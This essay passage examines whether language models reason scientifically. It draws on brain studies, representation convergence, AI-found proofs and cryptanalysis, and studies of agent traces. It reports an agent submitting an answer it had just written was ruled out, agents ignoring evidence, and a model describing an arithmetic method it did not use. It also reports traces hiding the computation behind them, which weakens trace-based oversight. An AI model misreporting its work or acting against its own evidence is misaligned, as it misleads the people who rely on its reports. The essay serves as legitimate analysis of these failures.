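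Similarities in behaviour have the same limits. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that reasoning models write most on the problems that take people longest. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the extra writing reflects extra work. They made one reasoning model write more, less or nothing before answering. In five of six tasks, its accuracy hardly changed. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with longer solutions. The experiment used only one model, but it shows that researchers can test whether a correlation reflects a shared process by changing one of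 the correlated variables.

Tosato and colleagues propose comparing the errors that brains and language models make when parts of them are disrupted. Strokes and electrical stimulation disrupt parts of the brain, and researchers can disable or activate parts of a model at will. If comparable disruptions caused comparable errors, that would suggest that brains and models use similar algorithms.

### Logic without the language network

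In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) asked whether people reason with the parts of the brain that process language. They first found each person's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left hemisphere that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Then they scanned the same people during reasoning tasks.

In the test of induction, people saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. They guessed the rule, tried it on a new list and revised their guess until they got it right. In a control task, they were told the rule and only had to apply it. In the test of deduction, people judged short arguments. Given the rule that a block isn't yellow if it is large, an easy argument was that the block is large, so it isn't yellow, and a harder one was that the block is yellow, so it isn't large.

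Both arguments are valid and about equally hard to read, so a difference in brain activity should reflect the difficulty of the logic. The language network was active while people read the arguments, but no more active for hard arguments than for easy ones. It responded slightly more to finding a rule than to applying one, but its response to sentences was over four times as strong. Finding rules engaged the multiple demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. Deduction engaged areas outside both networks.

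Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., whose language areas were extensively damaged. They scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But S.A. found 19 of 25 rules about lists and G.S. found 39 of 40, which is normal performance. On puzzles about patterns of shapes, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

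Two patients are a small sample, but they are enough to show that some people can reason this way with very little language. The evidence is stronger for induction than for deduction, because the patients could not do the verbal arguments and the shape puzzles involve both kinds of reasoning. Guessing rules about lists is much simpler than forming a hypothesis about Mars, but it includes several of the activities of science, since people form a hypothesis, derive what it predicts for a new list and revise it if the prediction fails.

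These findings limit what researchers can learn about scientific reasoning from brain alignment. Schrimpf and colleagues, and later Hadidi and colleagues, analysed recordings from the language network. If people don't reason in that network, a model could match it perfectly and still have nothing in common with the way people find a rule. Language models may also reason well without resembling the multiple demand network, and the separation of language from logic in human brains does not show that a network trained on language can't do logic. To learn whether people and models reason alike, researchers would have to compare them while both are solving problems.

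### Language as a source of concepts

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) think that findings of this kind understate the role of language. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, they argue that a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out and that hardly anyone could invent alone. Number words are their clearest example. People without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if they live in a culture that uses numbers. Children born deaf who have no conventional sign language have difficulty with some kinds of spatial reasoning and with understanding what others think. In experiments, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and interfering with people's use of language makes rules harder to learn.

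On this view, learning to predict text gives a model the same store of abstractions, which explains why training on language has produced more general abilities than training on other data. Rothschild's argument about the compactness of language, described earlier, is similar.

The two groups disagree about some of the evidence. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning. Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas that serve other functions, so a stroke often damages both. A patient who has lost language but can still reason is therefore more informative than one who has lost both. They also say that many of the interference experiments lack a non-verbal distraction of equal difficulty, so it's unclear whether language or attention was responsible.

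But the two positions are compatible on the main point. S.A. and G.S. lost their language as adults, long after they had learned to count. Kean and colleagues studied how adults reason and say that their findings don't address the role of language in acquiring logical concepts. People may need language to learn the concept of an ellipse or an inverse square, and then reason with it in a format other than language. If so, people and language models could have many of the same concepts because both learned them from language, without processing them alike. That would support the claim that models have representations useful for science, but it would give no reason to expect their mechanisms to resemble a brain's.

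### Do networks converge on one representation?

A bolder hypothesis would explain why brains and models should be alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. All the data come from one world, they argue, so networks that model the data well should end up modelling the same thing. If they are right, brains might be converging on that representation too.

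One of the measures that Huh and colleagues used counts shared neighbours. For each item i, such as a picture and its caption, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in network X and in network Y. The score is the average over all items of

(number of neighbours on both lists) / k

If k is 2, and the nearest neighbours of "Mars" are "Venus" and "Jupiter" in one network but "Venus" and "chocolate" in the other, "Mars" adds 1/2 to the score, because one of its two neighbours is the same in both. More capable vision and language models had higher scores.

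*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that similarity scores between networks can rise just because the networks get bigger. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by scrambling which items correspond and checking how high the best score then gets. After the correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close those items were.

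*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The measure of neighbours was local and ignored exact distances, while the measures of overall geometry were global and depended on them. The researchers therefore devised a global measure that also ignores exact distances. They joined all the items in each network using the set of links with the shortest total length, then counted how many links the two networks shared. After the same correction, this measure also showed convergence between vision and language models, which generally increased with the models' capability. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when the lengths of the links also had to match, which suggests that the models converge on which items are related rather than how strongly.

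Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models with one another, using similarity analysis on ordinary web text. The models' patterns of distance between sentences had a correlation of about 0.53 across all pairs, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. So the models were fairly consistent in placing a sentence about planets far from one about cooking, but hardly consistent at all in how they arranged very similar sentences. Wu and Khosla measured how much agreement there is at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues studied whether agreement grows as models become more capable, so the two results don't contradict each other.

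They also changed the sentences given to one model in each pair but not those given to the other. Changes to logical scope, such as the difference between "not every planet has a moon" and "every planet has no moon", reduced the agreement more than changes to syntax, to who did what to whom, or to the order of a discourse. The models therefore share some sensitivity to logic as well as to topic.

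For science, weak agreement about closely related ideas matters more than strong agreement about broad topics. Kepler's circle and ellipse were closely related ideas about the same planet, but the difference between them was important. Representations can also converge for reasons other than the structure of the world. Language models train on much of the same text, and people learn concepts from one another. Astronomers, for example, agreed closely about the heavens because they had all read Ptolemy.

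The orbit experiments give a further reason for doubt. The networks learned from the same planetary motion, but a choice about their input determined whether they learned a Newtonian or a Keplerian account of it.

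## Whether AI systems that produce scientific results reason scientifically

Most of the people in these brain studies were reading or listening, so their recordings reveal little about how people make discoveries. AI systems made many discoveries in 2026, and there are now detailed accounts of how some of them happened. But we can't tell from a correct result alone whether a system reasoned soundly or produced many candidates and let a checker discard the bad ones.

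### Two results in theoretical computer science

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

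determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger grids, half of the determinant's terms have minus signs and none of the permanent's do. The minus signs make the determinant easier to compute, because they allow shortcuts. For an n × n grid, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows only polynomially with n. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

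exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c greater than zero. Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n however large k is, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof gives the same kind of bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs seem to work by compressing circuits intricately and then using diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Finding such a proof involves deriving consequences and also inventing an approach, since the problem statement doesn't suggest compressing anything. But Valiant had already supplied the hypothesis, and nobody had to notice an anomaly or design an experiment. The proof checker Lean tested the result by verifying every logical step, a role that observation plays in astronomy.

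The October result refuted hypotheses that many researchers had relied on. In the 3SUM problem, one has n numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had barely improved on it. Researchers therefore adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and a similar hypothesis that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network requires an exponent of 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the improvement is a factor of

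(10⁶)² / (10⁶)^1.9992 = 10^0.0048 ≈ 1.01

which is worthless in practice, but the hypothesis ruled out any reduction in the exponent.

Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified, strengthened and extended it. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices by skipping operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other multiplication methods and failed. The 1982 method works because it relies on a 1981 identity with the right structure. This is redeployment in Churchland's sense, and it includes the step he left unexplained, recognising that an old tool fits a new problem.

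People also contributed a great deal in advance by proving that a fast algorithm for one problem about triangles in networks would give faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. They meant these proofs as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. When Claude found a fast algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, the same proofs gave faster algorithms for the other problems.

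### Breaking a signature scheme

Anthropic has published more about how its model attacked HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but not whether HAWK's lattice had one that was feasible to find. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The expected amount of computation needed to recover a key in the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the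 attack and withdrew the scheme.

The work on HAWK involved a wider range of scientific activities than the proofs did. Several copies of the model reviewed the literature, ran computational experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and eventually they agreed. The model then built a complete test of the attack. So the copies formed a hypothesis, derived consequences, tested them and revised a mistaken judgement. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

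In Anthropic's other main attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, the model needed prompting from a researcher to pursue a new result. At first it refused to look for an improvement, saying that AES was the most-studied cipher of its type and there was nothing easy to find, much as LeConte had reasoned about flying machines. The researcher replied that models tend not to try such problems because they think they are impossible. Over the next few days, the researcher told the model twice more to aim for something new and once stopped it from switching to a different cipher. The model then proposed and rejected several ideas before finding one that made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster.

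This fits Felin and Holweg's view that discovery begins with a belief the evidence doesn't yet support. Here a person supplied the belief, but the messages contained no cryptographic ideas. If the model lacked only a few sentences of encouragement, developers could presumably make it persist by default. Anthropic published the strongest attacks it had found, so we can't tell from its account how often the same process fails.

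### Agents in simulated laboratories

Researchers have to examine agents' failures as well as their successes to find out how they usually work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. In some tasks the agent only had to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a melting crystal. In others it had to form and test hypotheses. For example, it was given a limited amount of a solution and had to identify the metal ions in it by adding reagents, watching for coloured solids and testing the colour of a flame.

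The agents did well on the known procedures and much worse on tasks that required hypotheses. In the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task about molecular structure, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. Giving agents the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run helped them with the known procedures, but on the tasks that required hypotheses, they improved only when given almost the whole solution.

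The most quoted findings come from 626 traces, or written records of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and linked the steps that the text connected. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of traces the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, in 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in just 26% it revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence. Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them.

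Some of the traces show seriously flawed reasoning. In one, Claude proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from only three. Claude wrote that this ruled out the proposed structure, but still submitted it as the answer, explaining that simulations can contain errors.

The percentages are harder to interpret. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if even one piece of evidence has no link to a later step, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to fail. This may be why Claude, the best performer, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, while GPT-OSS-120B, which made fewer hypotheses and observations, did so in 35%. Claude also labelled the traces and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, so evidence that an agent used without mentioning it would look ignored.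 The figure of 26% includes traces in which the first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise. The share of traces in which an agent met a contradiction and left it unresolved is more informative. It was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

### How people treat unexpected results

The study's main results have no human baseline, because Ríos-García and colleagues took their standards from the philosophy of science, such as Popper's account of conjecture and refutation, rather than from chemists attempting the same tasks. This matters because people often fall short of these standards. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists habitually ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong and that AI agents don't reliably do so, but it concedes that people acquire the habit only through training.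 It cites a 1960 experiment in which Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Most tried triples that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and announced rules like "numbers increasing by two". The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six of 29 students got it right the first time.

Trained scientists don't revise their beliefs at the first contrary result either. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings, where roughly half of the results were unexpected. The biologists usually blamed the method first, and began to reconsider their theories when unexpected results continued. Blaming the method first is often sensible, because experiments go wrong more often than well-supported theories do.

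Claude's suggestion that the simulation was at fault was therefore a normal scientific response. Its mistake was to submit its answer at that point, when a biologist who suspected the method would repeat the experiment or try another one. To find out whether agents make this mistake more often than people, researchers would have to give chemists the same tasks and score their notes in the same way. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether 26% is low.

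### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Researchers can change the evidence and see whether an agent's answer changes, rather than rely on what the agent writes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies this test to tasks in biological data analysis, using three versions of each task. One version had harmless changes, such as shuffled rows and new names, one lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and one had evidence that supported a different answer.

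Harmless changes had no more effect than rerunning the agent, with 98% agreement in both cases. Withdrawing the evidence should have made a large difference, but Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit that the benchmark awarded. They noticed the evidence was missing but often gave the original answer anyway. Even reversing the evidence often left their answers unchanged. The tests of Claude covered only 22 tasks, but they provide stronger evidence than a count of missing links in a trace. An answer that stays the same when its evidence disappears probably came from somewhere else, such as what the model already knew about biology.

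Relying on background knowledge can be good reasoning. A biologist who received data that contradicted a well-established finding might suspect a mislabelled file. But she would be expected to state that suspicion and, if the crucial data were missing, to say that she couldn't answer the question from this dataset.

Better instructions may help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent told only to plan its work moved from hypotheses to tests but never stated a belief and then updated it based on the evidence. The agent completed the full cycle when a protocol required it to record its confidence in each hypothesis and link every change to a specific piece of evidence. This result qualifies Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that scaffolds can't repair the problem, since neither of their two scaffolds required explicit revision. But an agent may record beliefs as required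 without using them to reach its answer.

### Hypotheses judged by the scientists they concern

The quality of an agent's hypotheses matters as well as what it does with them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*) gave 26 language models the puzzle and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not the papers' hypotheses. The models proposed their own, and 6,749 of the papers' authors each rated five of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them. Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in social science.

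Reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas than models without a trained chain of thought, which tended to propose similar ideas to one another. But every model, including systems that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses, such as that a drug has no effect on a disease, less often than people did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the training data. A null hypothesis is interesting only if people expected an effect, so proposing a good one requires some sense of what a field takes for granted, as Kepler needed to doubt that planets move in circles.

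The ratings are an imperfect measure of good hypotheses. Authors preferred ideas that resembled their own, and when deciding whether to adopt an idea, they weighed its probability more heavily than its novelty. By those criteria, astronomers in 1600 might have rated elliptical orbits poorly. None of the language models tested as judges gave ratings that correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, so they are no substitute for human judges. The study covers only how hypotheses are formed, because nobody tested whether the proposed ideas were true.

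### What a chain of thought reveals

Studies of traces assume that the text an agent writes is a fair record of how it reaches its answer. Writing intermediate steps lets a transformer compute more, as discussed earlier, but the steps don't have to describe the computation.

A transformer can do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text it produces. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on a version of the 3SUM problem. The networks couldn't solve the harder cases if they had to answer immediately, but they could if they first produced a row of dots. The dots carry no information about the numbers in the problem, so the useful computation must have happened in the activations. The networks learned to do this only with specially prepared training data, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models depend on hidden computation.

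Text that looks like reasoning can also be wrong without making the answer worse. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained transformers to find paths through mazes, with a record of a search algorithm's steps before each solution. When the researchers replaced each record with one from a different maze, the transformers found paths about as well as before. Researchers at Anthropic cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, which rarely changed the answer on some sets of questions but often did on others. This probably depends on difficulty, because a model needs its written steps to track a thousand shuffled cups but not to answer a question it can answer without writing anything.

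A model can also describe a method it didn't use. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. People can also misreport how they reached a decision. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality.

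Kambhampati concludes more broadly that language models do "approximate retrieval", piecing together likely answers from similar material in their training data. His group tested this with puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, but almost none when the group replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones and kept the logic the same. A system that had grasped the logic should have done about equally well on both versions.

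Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that such critiques tested models that are now obsolete. Results on the block puzzles partly support him. In 2024, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. The gap remained, but models had scored near zero on the disguised puzzles about a year and a half earlier. The proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence, because no proof of VP ≠ VNP existed for a model to retrieve, even approximately.

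Bubeck's reply is much less effective against the doubts about chains of thought. The experiments behind those doubts didn't measure ability, and a better model doesn't necessarily describe its own computation more accurately. Its descriptions might be less accurate, since a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. So one can accept that current models solve hard problems and still doubt that their traces explain how they do it.

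### From results to reasoning, and back

How strongly a correct result supports the claim that a system reasoned depends on how likely the result would otherwise have been. In terms of odds,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result, if it reasoned soundly) / P(result, if it did not)

Suppose an agent that reasons soundly answers a biology question correctly 90% of the time, and an agent that ignores the data and relies on memory is right 60% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the agent reasoned soundly by only 1.5. If sound reasoning would also find a particular proof 90% of the time, but an agent without it would find the proof one time in a thousand, then finding the proof multiplies those odds by 900.

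Someone who thinks language models do approximate retrieval can reply that search makes finding a proof more likely than this. Kambhampati has long proposed pairing language models with external checkers, so that the model generates candidates and the checker tests them. Lean could check the proofs, and running the attack could check the HAWK result. But a checker only rejects bad candidates, and there are far too many possible proofs to find a correct one by blind guessing. Something has to make good candidates common enough to find, as Felin argued about inventors. If a model does this with general procedures that suit the structure of the problem, it meets Buckner's lower bound for inference, even if many of its candidates are bad.

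The process also matters less in mathematics than in chemistry, because a complete proof contains its own justification, whether its author found it by insight or by a lucky mistake. But a molecule's name alone doesn't show that it is correct, so a chemist has no reason to believe an agent that names the right molecule after ignoring its spectrum. That agent may well be wrong about the next sample. Ríos-García and colleagues are right to ask for evidence about process in such cases. Their agents were so unreliable on the hardest tasks that the chance of solving one four to six times in a row fell below 5%.

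A poor trace is weak evidence that a system didn't reason, for the same reasons that chains of thought are unreliable. An agent may use evidence without mentioning it, or find an answer in its activations and write a clumsy justification afterwards. Human records are often no better. Kepler's derivation of his equal-area rule contained errors that cancelled out, and a scorer who read only that part of his work might have concluded that he couldn't reason. A tidy trace is also weak evidence of reasoning, as when the model said it had carried the 1 but hadn't.

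Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is a better test because it doesn't depend on the agent's written trace. It is the behavioural counterpart of the causal interventions researchers use to test for representation, and they could combine the two. For example, an agent's activations may encode that a spectrum contradicts its hypothesis. If switching that state off makes the agent more confident in its answer, the contradiction was affecting its judgement, even if the trace never mentions it. If nothing changes, the agent had represented the evidence without using it.

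### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians think that even perfect reasoning by machines would leave out the main purpose of mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accepted that language models can solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. According to the summary in the Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), solving problems is both a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. People who solve a famous problem have usually found a new idea, which others then simplify until it can go into a textbook. If machines produce verdicts of "true" and "false" faster than anyone can absorb them, solving a problem may no longer indicate that anyone has understood more.

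The orbit experiments are a small example of this gap between a proxy and its goal, since the network that predicted best was not the one that encoded forces. But the declaration is about what people understand, and a system could reason very well and still confuse its readers.

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly any human had understood any of the proofs at the time. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She found its central construction bizarre and its citations often irrelevant. Yet when she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a clear statement of what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled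 one from claims scattered through the paper. Poincaré would have wanted more, but Avigad lists giving an overview as part of understanding a proof, and the model did some of this.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that standards of understanding have always changed. He notes that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This is true, but specialists built that proof from ideas they had explained to one another, and when the Unique Games proof appeared, nobody had explained its ideas in this way.

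Machines can also do some of the simplifying. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut its formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and 76,000 lines of Lean is still far more than most people will read. The 3SUM algorithm is more encouraging, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood Claude's idea well enough to improve it, apply it to other problems, and explain why their own earlier attempts had failed.
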